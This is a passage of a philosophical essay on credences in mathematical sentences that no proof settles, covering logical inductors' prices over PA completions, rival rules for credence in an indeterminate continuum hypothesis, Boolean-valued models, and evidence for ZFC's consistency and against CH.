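Suppose a completion W has a probability of 0.1. As we take more and more of the sentences in W, the probability that they are all true decreases towards 0.1. It eventually falls below 0.2, so let A be a conjunction of finitely many sentences in W with a probability of, say, 0.15. W alone accounts for 0.1 of this, which is more than half.

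We can now find out whether any sentence S is in W. If it is, "S and A" is true in W, so its probability is at least 0.1. If it isn't, "S and A" has a probability of at most 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. A program can compare the day's price of "S and A" with half the day's price of A. The prices converge to the probabilities, so the comparison gives the right answer on all but finitely many days. W is therefore limit-computable. The same argument works if W has any positive probability, as long as we choose A so that W has more than half of A's probability.

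The set of all arithmetical truths isn't limit-computable, because no program can settle on the right answer for every Pi-2 sentence. The reasoner's prices therefore give this set probability 0 in the limit. The argument assumes only that the prices are computable and converge to coherent limits, so it applies to any reasoner with these properties.

This result is less serious than it sounds. Every particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability 0, including the one that comes up. The inductor gives positive probability to any finite collection of arithmetical truths, because PA can't refute their conjunction. It gives probability 0 to every completion of PA that isn't limit-computable, whether true or false.

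The realist's one complaint is that the argument rules out an inductor giving positive probability to the true completion of PA, but leaves open whether it could give positive probability to a false one. Some completions of PA are limit-computable. We can construct one by going through all the sentences in order and adding each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already added, revising the list whenever a contradiction turns up. This completion must contain false sentences, since the set of true sentences isn't limit-computable.

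No single sentence of arithmetic picks out the true completion of PA, because PA plus any one true sentence still has many completions. The zero is therefore the limit of the joint prices of longer and longer lists of true sentences, not the price of any single share. For every inductor over PA, some finite list of true sentences has a joint limiting price of less than one in a million. But we can build another inductor that gives the same list a limiting price of 0.99, by adding a trader with that target.

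## Credence in a sentence that may have no truth value

A realist with a credence in CH thinks she is ignorant of a fact. Pluralists like Hamkins deny that there is such a fact, and many people are unsure who is right. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.6 that CH is determinate, and credence 0.3 that it is true if it is determinate. She then has credence 0.18 (0.6 × 0.3) that CH is determinately true, 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7) that it is determinately false, and 0.4 that it is indeterminate. What should her credence in CH itself be?

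Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for vague words like "rich" and "tall". On Hartry Field's view, her credence in CH should equal her credence that CH is determinately true, which is 0.18. On the classical view, her credences must obey the ordinary laws of probability, so she has to divide the remaining 0.4 between CH and its negation, in any proportion. On Nicholas Smith's view, a credence is an expected truth value. If we count an indeterminate sentence as half true, she adds half of the 0.4 to 0.18 and gets 0.38.

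| Sentence | Field's rule | Classical rule | Expected truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH | 0.18 | 0.18 to 0.58 | 0.38 |
| not-CH | 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CH or not-CH | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| CH and not-CH | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

### Field's rule

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), Field responds to Timothy Williamson's argument that every question has a determinate answer. Applied to the continuum hypothesis (CH), the argument begins with "CH or not-CH". If CH, then it is a determinate fact that CH, and likewise for not-CH. So either way, there is a determinate fact about CH. Field accepts "CH or not-CH" but denies that CH implies "determinately CH".

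Write D(S) for "it is determinate that S". Field starts with an ordinary probability function P and defines the mathematician's credences, Q, by

Q(S) = P(D(S)).

Field uses Q for a person's actual degrees of belief, and regards the classical probability function P as a fiction that helps us calculate Q. If someone's credences in the continuum hypothesis (CH) and its negation add up to 0.6, the missing 0.4 measures how far she regards CH as indeterminate. She can therefore treat CH as indeterminate without having a word for indeterminacy. If she is sure that a sentence is determinate, the usual laws of probability apply to her credences in it and its negation. Con(ZFC), which states that ZFC is consistent, is a sentence of arithmetic, so a mathematician who agrees with Feferman that arithmetical sentences are determinate can still give it a credence of 0.9 and its negation 0.1.

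Field illustrates the extreme case with an example of Robert Brandom's. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, with exactly the same mathematical properties. In the example, an isolated community discovers them independently and calls them / and \\. Field thinks there is no fact about whether / is i or −i, so we should give credence 0 to both "/ = i" and "\\ = i", but 1 to the claim that one or the other is true. Someone certain that CH is indeterminate would similarly give 0 to both CH and not-CH. She would also give 0 to "1 + 1 = 3", but she would give its negation 1.

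It may also be indeterminate whether CH is determinate. Suppose the mathematician assigns 0.1 of the 0.4 to this possibility. Field's rule then gives 0.6 to "CH is determinate" and only 0.3 to "CH is indeterminate".

One could object that Field explains what it is to regard a sentence as indeterminate, but not what it is for a sentence to be indeterminate. He compares determinacy with objective chance. Nobody has managed to define chance in other terms, but we understand the word because we know how beliefs about chances should affect our other credences. Field also thinks that regarding CH as indeterminate affects mathematical work. A set theorist whose credences in CH and not-CH add up to 1 may wonder which is true, while one who thinks CH is indeterminate will consider both worth developing.

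### Buying both tickets

Field's rule seems to expose a bookmaker to a sure loss. A gambler can buy a ticket on CH for 18 cents and one on not-CH for 42 cents. If exactly one ticket pays $1, the bookmaker loses 40 cents.

But as Williams explains, the sure-loss argument depends on what a ticket pays if its sentence is indeterminate, and different payoffs support different rules for credences. Jeff Paris proved that de Finetti's theorem still holds if we replace the truth values with whatever the tickets pay. Field's prices are right for tickets that pay only if their sentence is determinately true. The gambler who buys both tickets then gains 40 cents if CH is determinate and loses 60 cents if it isn't. By the bookmaker's credences, the gambler's average gain is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.

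A bookmaker who uses Field's prices does lose money if an exchange will pay a dollar for any pair of tickets on a sentence and its negation. Field could say that tickets the exchange accepts are different tickets, whose prices needn't match anyone's credences. But the bookmaker would still have to price them, and the two prices would have to add up to $1. Field's rule doesn't determine how to divide the extra 40 cents between them.

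Someone who follows the classical rule can agree with Field that a ticket paying only on determinate truth is worth 18 cents. She would say this price reflects her credence in "CH is determinately true", and that she also has a credence in CH itself, which may be higher. Field thinks there is no such further credence. The tickets can't settle this disagreement because both sides price them the same way.

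### Dividing the remainder

Let x be the mathematician's credence in CH on the assumption that it is indeterminate. The classical rule gives

P(CH) = 0.18 + 0.4x,

which ranges from 0.18 to 0.58. We can think of x as the weight she gives to those ways of making the word "set" precise on which CH is true.

The obvious objection is that x is arbitrary. Suppose two mathematicians agree about how likely CH is to be determinately true, determinately false or indeterminate, but one chooses x = 0.1 and the other x = 0.9. Their credences in CH are then 0.22 and 0.54. If CH is indeterminate, no fact about CH makes one choice of x better than another, whereas if two historians have different credences about what Caesar ate for breakfast, one may be closer to the truth.

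Field insists on the difference between questions we can't answer and questions that have no answer. Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that no observation could show whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein didn't. Under the classical rule, a follower of Lorentz and a follower of Einstein could both have a credence of 0.5 that the events are absolutely simultaneous. They would still differ in their credence that the question has an answer, so the rule preserves Field's distinction, but it allows Einstein's follower to have a credence that seems to have no purpose.

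The mathematician could refuse to choose x. We would then describe her with a set of probability functions, one for each value of x. It would be indeterminate which number from 0.18 to 0.58 is her credence in CH, but every function in the set would give "CH or not-CH" a probability of 1. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) uses indeterminate credences of this general kind for a different problem. It applies an account of truth designed for sentences like "this sentence is not true" to situations in which a person's credences can undermine themselves.

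The lowest values in the mathematician's set are 0.18 for CH and 0.42 for not-CH, the same as Field's, but they represent a different attitude. If she became certain that CH is indeterminate, her credence in it would range from 0 to 1, which would naturally be described as suspending judgement. Under Field's rule, her credence would be exactly 0. The view of truth behind Field's rule is that a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation. Williams notes that philosophers sometimes take this view to support a range of credences instead of a low credence.

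The classical rule also conflicts with the plausible principle that anyone certain of a sentence should be certain that it is determinate. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* finds that this principle leads to a puzzle with few further assumptions. If the mathematician becomes certain of CH and updates her credences in the standard way, her new credence in "CH is determinately true" is 0.18/P(CH). The principle requires this to be 1, so P(CH) must have been 0.18. By the same reasoning, P(not-CH) must have been 0.42. These are Field's numbers, and they add up to 0.6, but the classical rule requires them to add up to 1.

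A defender of the classical rule has to reject the principle. Rejecting it seems reasonable if being certain of CH is like adopting it as an axiom. A pluralist who adopts CH limits her attention to the universes where it is true, but she doesn't forget that there are others. With x = 0.5, her credence that CH is determinately true would rise from 0.18 to 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. If she instead learned that CH is determinately true, she should update on that sentence, and the classical rule would then make her certain of it.

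### Counting indeterminate sentences as half true

Smith designed his rule for people who are unsure both of the facts and of how to apply a vague word to them. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, illustrates it with Don, who has one of two heights. Suppose we give the first height a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and "Don is tall" is true to degree 0.4 at the first height and 0.6 at the second. Under the rule, our credence that Don is tall should be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.

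The mathematician's credence in CH is 0.18 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0 = 0.38. The choice of 0.5 needs a reason. Williams suggests asking what credence an omniscient person would have in a sentence with a third status, neither simply true nor simply false. If that credence is 0, the mathematician's credence in CH is 0.18, as under Field's rule. If it is 1, her credences in CH and not-CH are 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.4.

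Treating CH as half true also causes trouble in logic. Degree theories usually say that "A or B" is as true as the truer of A and B, and "A and B" is as true as the less true of them. If CH is half true, then "CH or not-CH" and "CH and not-CH" are both half true. The mathematician therefore has a credence of 0.8 in a theorem of ZFC and 0.2 in a contradiction. As with intuitionistic credences, she needn't be certain of a sentence that follows from CH and also from not-CH. She must give it at least 0.8, whereas Field's rule and the classical rule both require 1.

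Learning a sentence that may be half true can also leave someone less than certain of it. In one way to update that Williams describes, we multiply the weight of each possibility by the sentence's degree of truth there, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. When the mathematician learns CH, the weight of the possibility that it is determinately true stays at 0.18, the weight of its being indeterminate falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the weight of its being false becomes 0. After rescaling, her credence in CH is (0.18 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.38, or about 0.74.

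A defender can reply that anyone who believes in half-truths should expect an unusual logic. Paris's theorem shows that these credences also avoid a sure loss, provided that a ticket on a half-true sentence pays 50 cents. A ticket on "CH and not-CH" is then worth 0.4 × 50 cents = 20 cents. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński doubt that the usual notion of a bet is of much use outside classical logic, and propose two other ways to understand sure-loss arguments there. Even if the sure-loss argument works, the defender's reply doesn't help a pluralist like Hamkins much. "CH and not-CH" is false in every universe he believes in, so he has no reason to give it a credence of 0.2.

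Keefe has a different objection. Suppose Bob and Cam know exactly how tall Tek is, and he is a borderline case. Bob may be a little readier than Cam to call him tall, so we would expect their credences to differ, but Smith's formula gives them both a credence equal to the actual degree of truth of "Tek is tall". A referee pointed out that ordinary probability theory also relies on objective truth values. Keefe answers that in the ordinary case people can still disagree about how likely each possibility is, whereas Bob and Cam's knowledge of Tek's height leaves them only one possibility.

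We could let Bob and Cam be unsure of the degree of truth and average over the degrees they consider possible. Two set theorists who are certain that CH is indeterminate could then also have different credences in it. But this brings back the arbitrariness of the classical rule, since nothing seems to show whether an indeterminate CH is true to degree 0.5 or 0.3.

### The rule that logical inductors follow

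The limiting prices of a logical inductor obey the laws of probability, so they follow the classical rule. If the prices of CH and not-CH settled at Field's 18 and 42 cents, a trader could buy one share of each every day and gain about 40 cents a day in every open world. If "CH or not-CH" settled at 80 cents, a trader could gain about 20 cents a day by buying it.

An inductor over ZFC has no price for "CH is determinate", because the language of set theory has no such sentence. We could add two sentences, D(CH) and D(not-CH), with axioms on which D(CH) implies CH and D(not-CH) implies not-CH. We could also add a trader with suitable targets, as we did to choose the limiting price of an independent sentence. The price of D(CH) would then approach 18 cents and the price of D(not-CH) 42 cents, while the price of CH could approach any target between 18 and 58 cents. Field's numbers would be prices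 of the new sentences, not of CH. The designer's free choice of a target for CH corresponds to the mathematician's free choice of x.

### A share of the universes

A pluralist might hope to remove this arbitrariness by letting x be the share of universes in which CH is true. "CH or not-CH" is true in every universe, so its share would be 1, and we could keep classical logic.

In *Inductive reasoning*, Shipman (2000) makes a similar suggestion about the generalised continuum hypothesis (GCH), which extends CH to all infinite sets. He compares it with the trillionth binary digit of Chaitin's number Omega, whose digits form a random sequence in a precise sense. We will never know this digit. Anyone who thinks arithmetical truth is definite will say the digit is already 0 or 1, so a probability of 0.5 only expresses our ignorance. But if we aren't talking about any particular universe of sets,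 a probability for GCH could be an objective fact about the class of universes in which it is true.

Measuring a sentence's probability by the share of universes in which it is true wouldn't help with most of what mathematicians call "probably true". Steiner (2000), in *Inductive reasoning*, replied that he had been thinking of sentences that the axioms decide, though nobody knows which way. If the axioms prove such a sentence, it is true in every universe that satisfies them, so its share is 1 whether or not anyone has found the proof.

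Even for GCH and CH, believing in many universes doesn't give us a way to measure the share in which each sentence is true. We can't count them, because each sentence is true in infinitely many universes and false in infinitely many others. The share we get from an infinite list can depend on its order. If we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half seem to be even, but if we list two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, only a third do. The universes have no natural order for us to use.

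We could try choosing a universe at random by starting with a countable model M of ZFC in which CH is true and enlarging it with a table of 0s and 1s, tossing a fair coin for each cell. With probability 1, CH is true in the enlarged model if the table has one row and false if it has ℵ₂ rows (as M defines ℵ₂). The result depends entirely on the size of the table, and pluralism gives no reason to prefer either size.

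### Probabilities from Boolean-valued models

Shipman wondered whether a version of Cohen's method, forcing, could supply the missing probabilities. Dana Scott and Robert Solovay adapted forcing so that a sentence can have values other than true and false. The values form a Boolean algebra, so they combine like regions of a map. The value of "A and B" is the overlap of A's region and B's region, the value of "A or B" is the two regions together, and the value of "not-A" is everything outside A's region. The whole map is the value 1 and the empty region is the value 0. All the axioms of ZFC have the value 1, and the conclusion of a valid argument never has a smaller region than the overlap of its premises' regions.

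These values aren't probabilities, because regions have no assigned sizes, and neither of two regions has to contain the other. Shipman knew of models in which CH has the value 0 and others in which it has the value 1. He asked whether CH could have a value in between, and whether we could turn such values into probabilities.

CH has the value 0 or 1 in the usual models because of a symmetry. Suppose that, in Cohen's construction, one condition p (a finite part of the table) forced CH and another condition q forced not-CH. Swapping 0 and 1 in every cell where p and q disagree turns p into a condition compatible with q. This new condition still forces CH, because CH doesn't mention the table and the swap is a symmetry of the whole set of conditions. Combining it with q would then force both CH and not-CH, which is impossible.

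Simpson (2000), in *Inductive reasoning*, answered Shipman by combining an algebra B₁ that gives CH the value 1 with an algebra B₂ that gives it the value 0. The product of B₁ and B₂ consists of pairs, with one value from each, and we combine pairs one component at a time. Every axiom of ZFC has the value (1, 1), CH has the value (1, 0), and not-CH has the value (0, 1). So the value of CH is strictly between the smallest value, (0, 0), and the largest, (1, 1).

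Simpson then gives CH a probability of 1/2, using what he calls an obvious map from the product to an algebra with four elements. The choice of map isn't quite so obvious, because there are many, each depending on which values in B₁ and B₂ count as true. The choice doesn't affect CH, however, since every such map takes 1 to 1 and 0 to 0. We can also avoid the map, because (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) already form a Boolean algebra inside the product. If we give (1, 0) a probability of a and (0, 1) a probability of 1 − a, the laws of probability hold on these four values. The construction therefore allows Simpson's 1/2, but it works equally well for any other a from 0 to 1.

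The product of B₁ and B₂ can't give an arithmetical sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Forcing doesn't change arithmetical truths, so Con(ZFC) has the same value in B₁ as in B₂. Its value in the product is therefore (1, 1) or (0, 0), and its probability is 1 or 0.

Shipman (2000), in *Boolean-valued models*, had already thought of the product but found it unsatisfactory, because he wanted an objective probability and the product only combines a universe in which CH is true with one in which it is false. Simpson mentions one algebra that does come with probabilities, which adds a random real number to the universe. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the claim that a particular binary digit of the new number is 1, but a similar symmetry argument shows that CH still has a probability of 0 or 1.

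A more general construction gives every independent sentence an intermediate value. According to *Boolean valued models* (Butz 2000), each consistent theory has a Boolean-valued model in which only its theorems have the value 1. We can build one by taking enough ordinary models of the theory that every sentence it doesn't prove is false in at least one of them. The value of a sentence is then the set of those models in which it is true. Some of these models have different natural numbers, so Con(ZFC) also gets an intermediate value if it is independent of ZFC.

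We need a probability distribution over the models to assign numbers to these sets of models. Choosing such a distribution amounts, by Gaifman's theorem, to choosing coherent credences that give every axiom credence 1. A pluralist who wants to base her credence in CH on the share of universes where CH is true must therefore choose that credence, or something equivalent, before she can calculate the share.

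## Evidence for sentences that no proof settles

If a credence in an independent sentence is a belief about something, evidence should be able to change it. Mathematicians act as if it can. They give reasons for trusting ZFC, and some have offered arguments about CH that they expect to persuade others.

### A century without a contradiction

The most common reason for believing Con(ZFC) is that nobody has found a contradiction. *Truth and Consistency*, a mailing-list post, quotes Michael Dummett on Field's argument that if ZF were inconsistent, someone would probably have discovered it by now. The post treats this as a good reason to keep using ZFC. But the lack of a known contradiction may only show that any contradictions are very long or very strange.

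Suppose, with invented numbers, that a logician in the 1920s gave credence 0.5 to ZFC being consistent, 0.4 to it having a contradiction short enough for people to find within a century, and 0.1 to it having only longer ones. She isn't perfectly coherent, because she is unsure about the result of a finite search. A century without a contradiction rules out the second possibility. Her credence in consistency rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and her credence that there are only longer contradictions rises to about 0.17. To end up at 0.9, she would have had to start out thinking consistency nine times as likely as there being only contradictions too long to find.

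Koskensilta (2013), in *extramathematical notions and the CH*, asks why the same reasoning doesn't show that ZFC can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, since people had looked for a proof and failed. But a failed search may only mean that a proof is hard to find, and a contradiction could be hard to find too.

An even simpler example is the theory we get by adding to ZFC the axiom that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. Nobody has derived a contradiction from this theory either, but it is inconsistent unless the digit is a 7, so we should give it only about a 10% chance of being consistent. Failure to find a contradiction is good evidence of consistency only if we would probably have found one had the theory been inconsistent.

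There is some reason to think that if ZFC were inconsistent, someone would have found a contradiction by now. Every sentence is provable in an inconsistent theory, so people working on different problems might have come across a contradiction, whereas they would be unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis by accident. People also found contradictions quickly in some other foundations. Frege published the first volume of his system in 1893, and Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in 1902. Rosser found one in Quine's system of 1940 within two years. But these cases are a biased sample, because we only know a system is inconsistent if somebody has found a contradiction in it.

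### Small numbers and short proofs

Con(ZFC) is the statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so each proof that people have checked is one case of it. All these proofs are short compared with most proofs. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that evidence of this kind has no weight in arithmetic. He reasoned that our sample is always biased, because there are infinitely many numbers, their size affects their properties, and we can only check small ones.

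George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 illustrates the danger of generalizing from checked cases. Pólya counted prime factors with repetition, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He checked up to 1,500 and found that at least half of the numbers up to any point in that range had an odd number of prime factors. The pattern first fails at 906,150,257.

Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), still thinks small numbers are a biased sample but now believes that the bias helps. A thousand professional athletes are an unrepresentative sample for testing a claim about the limits of human strength, but they make the test harder to pass. Small numbers also make for a harder test, because they combine important properties in unusual ways. For example, the only numbers that are both square and in the Fibonacci sequence are 0, 1 and 144. General claims also tend to fail at the extremes, which is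 why Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, the smallest even number. Baker concludes that checking the first thousand numbers gives some support to a conjecture, though not enough to settle it.

Goldbach's conjecture has a more specific defence. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, points out that larger even numbers can generally be written as a sum of two primes in more ways, and that those around 100,000 can be written in at least 500 ways. A counterexample is therefore most likely to be small, but computers have checked every even number up to about 4 × 10^18 without finding one.

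Paseau also argues that the early cases must provide most of the support for any conjecture. If each new case raises our confidence a little, the increases must eventually become so small that all the remaining ones together add almost nothing, because confidence can't exceed 1. This is correct, but we can't infer from it when that happens or whether our confidence is then near 1 or near 0.1.

We have no count for ZFC like the one for Goldbach's conjecture, so no calculation suggests that a contradiction would be short. But logicians have tested ZFC on the extreme cases that led to contradictions in other systems. Russell's contradiction came from the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, and Rosser's came from the collection of all ordinals. ZFC's axioms block both arguments.

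### What the axioms describe

*truth and consistency*, another mailing-list post, discusses a second reason for trusting ZFC, that its axioms fit an intuitive picture due to Cantor. In the modern version, sets form in stages, and each stage contains every set whose members come from earlier stages. No stage contains a set of all sets, so the picture explains why Russell's contradiction doesn't arise. If the picture describes something, the axioms are true of it and can't lead to a contradiction.

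This reason counts against long contradictions as well as short ones, because true axioms have no false consequences, however long the proof. But it is only as strong as our grasp of the picture. Frege found it obvious that every property determines a set, and he was wrong. People who doubt that "every set of natural numbers" is definite will also doubt that we understand "every set whose members come from earlier stages".

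A consistency proof would not remove the need for evidence like this. As Paseau notes, it would rely on a stronger theory that we would also need a reason to trust. Friedman (2003), in *Is ZFC consistent?*, adds that a proof within ZFC would immediately show that ZFC is inconsistent.

Agreement between stronger theories can still provide evidence. One theory might add to ZFC the axiom that every set is constructible, and another the axiom that there is a measurable cardinal. Scott showed that these axioms contradict each other. But the first theory proves no sentences of arithmetic that ZFC doesn't already prove, so the two theories can't contradict each other about arithmetic unless the second is inconsistent.

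Theories with very different origins can also be equally safe from contradiction. The axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice, says that in every infinite game of a certain kind, one of the players has a winning strategy. Woodin showed that ZF with this axiom is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is consistent. People studying games and people studying large cardinals have therefore been testing the same claim in different ways. Each theory also proves Con(ZFC). The evidence from the two groups isn't entirely independent, since both theories include ZF, but their shared failure to find a contradiction adds some evidence beyond the record of ZFC alone.

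The evidence is weaker for the claim that everything ZFC proves about numbers is true. The post *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC* describes Nik Weaver's view that ZFC is probably consistent but probably proves something false about numbers. When Tim Chow replied that people have looked hard for false theorems and found none, Weaver answered, "How would we know?" His question has force for some sentences. A calculation could expose a false Pi-1 theorem, but if ZFC proved that some machine halts when in fact it runs forever, nobody would ever see the prediction fail. Experience therefore supports the consistency of ZFC better than its 1-consistency, and the engineer who relies on calibration theorems needs 1-consistency.

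### Judging axioms by their consequences

Calculations are no help with CH, because neither CH nor its negation adds anything to what ZFC proves about numbers. In a 1947 essay, revised in 1964, Gödel proposed judging new axioms partly by their consequences. An axiom might make known results much easier to prove, solve problems, and explain so much that we should accept it as we would a good physical theory, even if it isn't obviously true.

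Bertrand Russell had suggested something similar in 1907. According to Paseau, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead held that we are justified in believing the axioms of arithmetic because they imply facts like 1 + 2 = 3, not the other way round. This method needs some facts that we already trust, because otherwise every axiom would confirm itself by implying itself.

Large cardinal axioms have consequences about numbers, such as Con(ZFC), that a calculation could refute, but Levy and Solovay showed that the familiar axioms leave CH open. Evidence about CH therefore has to come from its consequences for sets, some of which Gödel thought were implausible. For example, CH implies that there is an uncountable set of points on the line such that any collection of intervals reaching into every part of the line, however small their total length, contains all but countably many points of the set.

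Gödel took such consequences as evidence that CH is false. But ZFC alone also has surprising consequences. For example, it implies that we can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. Most mathematicians accept this result and conclude that their intuitions about arbitrary sets of points were poor. It is hard to see why intuition should be more reliable about the consequences of CH.

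### Freiling's darts

In 1986 Chris Freiling proposed a different kind of evidence. Suppose we assign to each number x from 0 to 1 a countable set of numbers, A(x), and then throw two darts at random at that interval.

1. The first dart hits some number x. We can cover the countable set A(x) with intervals whose total length is as small as we like, so the second dart has probability 0 of landing in it.
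2. The darts don't affect each other, so it shouldn't matter which we throw first. If the second hits y, the first should have probability 0 of landing in A(y).
3. It is therefore almost certain that neither dart lands in the other's set. So there must be at least one pair x and y for which x is not in A(y) and y is not in A(x).

Suppose we assign each real number x a countable set A(x) of real numbers. According to Freiling's axiom of symmetry, however we choose these sets, there are two different numbers such that neither is in the other's set. If the continuum hypothesis (CH) is true, the axiom is false. CH lets us arrange the real numbers in a list of length ℵ₁, in which each number has only countably many before it. Let A(x) contain x and everything before it. Of any two different numbers, the earlier one is then in the other's set.

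*Throwing Darts at a Ruler* (Morton, 2013) explains that, given ZFC, the axiom is equivalent to the negation of CH. To prove that the negation of CH implies the axiom, suppose CH is false and take any ℵ₁ numbers between 0 and 1. The countable sets assigned to them have at most ℵ₁ members in total, so some number y is in none of them. The set A(y) is countable, so it leaves out at least one of the ℵ₁ numbers. Neither that number nor y is in the other's set, as the axiom requires. This proof doesn't use probability, so the darts serve only to make the axiom believable.

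The second step is the weak point. Gwiazda (2012), in *Throwing Darts, Time, and the Infinite*, replies that if CH is true, the order of the throws does matter, because the second dart almost certainly lands later in the list than the first. In standard probability theory, "the second number comes later in the list" has probability 1 once we know where the first dart landed. Before we throw either dart, it has no probability, because the set of pairs that make it true is nonmeasurable, meaning the theory assigns it no size.

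Another post in the same thread, also called *Throwing Darts, Time, and the Infinite*, argues that giving up CH doesn't solve the problem, because the problem arises without it. Let κ be the smallest size of any set of numbers that doesn't have length 0, and let A be such a set of size κ. We can list the members of A so that each has fewer than κ before it. By the choice of κ, those earlier members form a set of length 0. If we throw darts until two land in A, each should almost certainly come later in the list than the other, which is impossible. The reasoning about symmetry seems to be at fault.

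### A spinner with a chance for everything

Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, tries to avoid this difficulty by arguing from objective chance. His main example is a spinner that stops at a random angle. He makes four assumptions about it:

- The spinner always stops at exactly one angle.
- The chance of any particular angle is 0.
- Every set of angles has some chance of containing the result.
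- If we have a countable list of sets that don't overlap, the chance that the result is in one of them is the sum of their chances.

Stefan Banach and Casimir Kuratowski proved in 1929 that these assumptions can't all hold if CH is true. The reason involves functions that take each positive whole number to a positive whole number. A function g eventually exceeds f if g(n) is greater than f(n) for all but finitely many n. For any countable list of functions, some function eventually exceeds them all. We can construct it by making its value at n greater than the values at n of the first n functions.

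If CH is true, we can arrange all the functions in a list of length ℵ₁. For each place in the list, we choose a new function that eventually exceeds every function up to that place. There are then as many chosen functions as angles, and for any function f, all but countably many of the chosen functions eventually exceed f. We match each angle with a different chosen function, so that the spinner picks a function g at random.

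The value g(1) is a whole number, so we can choose f(1) large enough that the chance of g(1) being f(1) or more is below 1/4. We then choose f(2) so that the chance of g(2) reaching it is below 1/8, f(3) for a chance below 1/16, and so on. These chances add up to less than 1/2, so there is more than a 1/2 chance that g is below f everywhere. But only countably many of the chosen functions fail to exceed f eventually, and a countable set of angles has chance 0. This is a contradiction, so if Hoek's assumptions are true, CH is false. Later results by Stanislaw Ulam and Solovay show that there would have to be far more than ℵ₂ real numbers.

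Most of the debate is about the third assumption. Giuseppe Vitali showed in 1905 that if every set of angles has a chance, some sets must have a different chance after we rotate them. Mathematicians usually keep the rotational symmetry and leave the chances of some sets undefined. Hoek gives up the symmetry, since no real spinner is perfectly fair. Solovay showed that giving every set a chance without this symmetry is consistent with ZFC if the existence of a measurable cardinal is.

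Hoek's positive argument starts with a lamp that sometimes blinks when we press a button, depending on a hidden random mechanism. After 81 blinks in 100 presses, we infer that the chance of a blink is about 80%. But if some events have no chance value, the blink might be one of them. We couldn't rule this out, because we wouldn't know how likely 81 blinks would be if it were true. Hoek concludes that ordinary statistics relies on the assumption that every event has a chance, and that the success of statistics is evidence for it.

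### Ignoring nonmeasurable sets

Yuanshan Li (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?* that statisticians can reasonably ignore nonmeasurable sets. The proof that such sets exist uses the axiom of choice, which says that we can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. Even if we could measure the spinner's angle perfectly, we would have no way to check whether it belonged to a set defined by unspecified choices. Other hypotheses will always fit the same data, but that doesn't undermine an inference unless we have reason to take them seriously.

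This seems to answer the argument about the lamp. Hoek had considered a similar objection and replied that if all observable events have chances, we should expect unobservable ones to have them too, just as green emeralds nearby are evidence that distant ones are green. But distance gives us no reason to expect a different colour, whereas Vitali's theorem shows that the unobservable sets don't behave like the observable ones. Hoek grants that this weakens his case, which probably now gives only slight support to the third assumption.

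An appendix to Li's paper separately objects that even if every set of angles has a chance, this refutes CH only if we also assume some form of the axiom of choice. Assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists, Solovay constructed a model in which a weaker axiom of choice holds and every set of real numbers is measurable, so ordinary length gives every set of angles a chance. CH also holds in this model, in the sense that every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the set of all real numbers. We cannot tell by observing a physical spinner whether its angles are better described by this model or by one in which the full axiom of choice holds.

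Hoek acknowledges in a footnote that one could reject the axiom of choice and keep CH, but thinks there are strong reasons to accept the axiom. Most mathematicians would agree, so they couldn't use Li's appendix to defend CH. But the appendix does show that experiments with spinners can count against CH only if we assume the axiom of choice, which experiments don't support.

### Woodin's change of mind

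Mathematical arguments have moved at least one expert both toward and away from CH. Around 2001 Woodin developed a case against CH using a stronger logic, in which forcing can't change which sentences are valid. He argued that any axiom settling a certain large class of questions in this logic would imply that CH is false.

By 2010 Woodin was exploring a strategy for showing that CH is true. He hopes to find a universe of sets, called Ultimate L, in which CH would be true. We could build it in stages, like Gödel's constructible sets, but it could also contain the large cardinals that Gödel's construction excludes. Hoek reports that, by Woodin's account, neither this strategy nor his earlier one had produced a conclusive result. Woodin seems to have changed his mind because of what he learned about how large cardinals relate to one another, much as a physicist might change sides as a theory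 develops.

### Three ways to read the evidence

A realist about sets reads all these arguments as evidence about whether CH is true. Someone else might read them as evidence about whether mathematicians will adopt CH as an axiom, or whether it is a useful one. The same evidence can affect the answers to these questions differently.

CH implies the existence of the strange uncountable set that bothered Gödel. If we share his intuition, this counts against the truth of CH. But it counts in favour of its usefulness, because CH lets mathematicians build examples that they can't build from ZFC alone. And it may have little effect on whether they adopt CH, since they can simply write "assume CH" at the start of a theorem. A mathematician who agreed with Gödel might end up with these credences:

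| Claim | For CH | For not-CH |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mathematicians will make it a standard axiom this century | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| It is useful as a working assumption | 0.95 | 0.9 |

Only the first row has to add up to 1, and that assumes she is sure CH has a truth value and follows the classical rule. In the second row, she thinks mathematicians will probably adopt neither CH nor its negation. In the third, both are useful, because many theorems follow from axioms that make CH false. The numbers in the last two rows are ordinary credences about people and their work, not credences in CH itself, so a pluralist like Hamkins can have them too.

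A non-realist therefore has to explain why the evidence should count, and predicting what mathematicians will adopt doesn't explain it. If each mathematician only tried to guess what the others would choose, Freiling's dart argument would matter only because people expected others to care about it. Somebody has to find the argument convincing for another reason.

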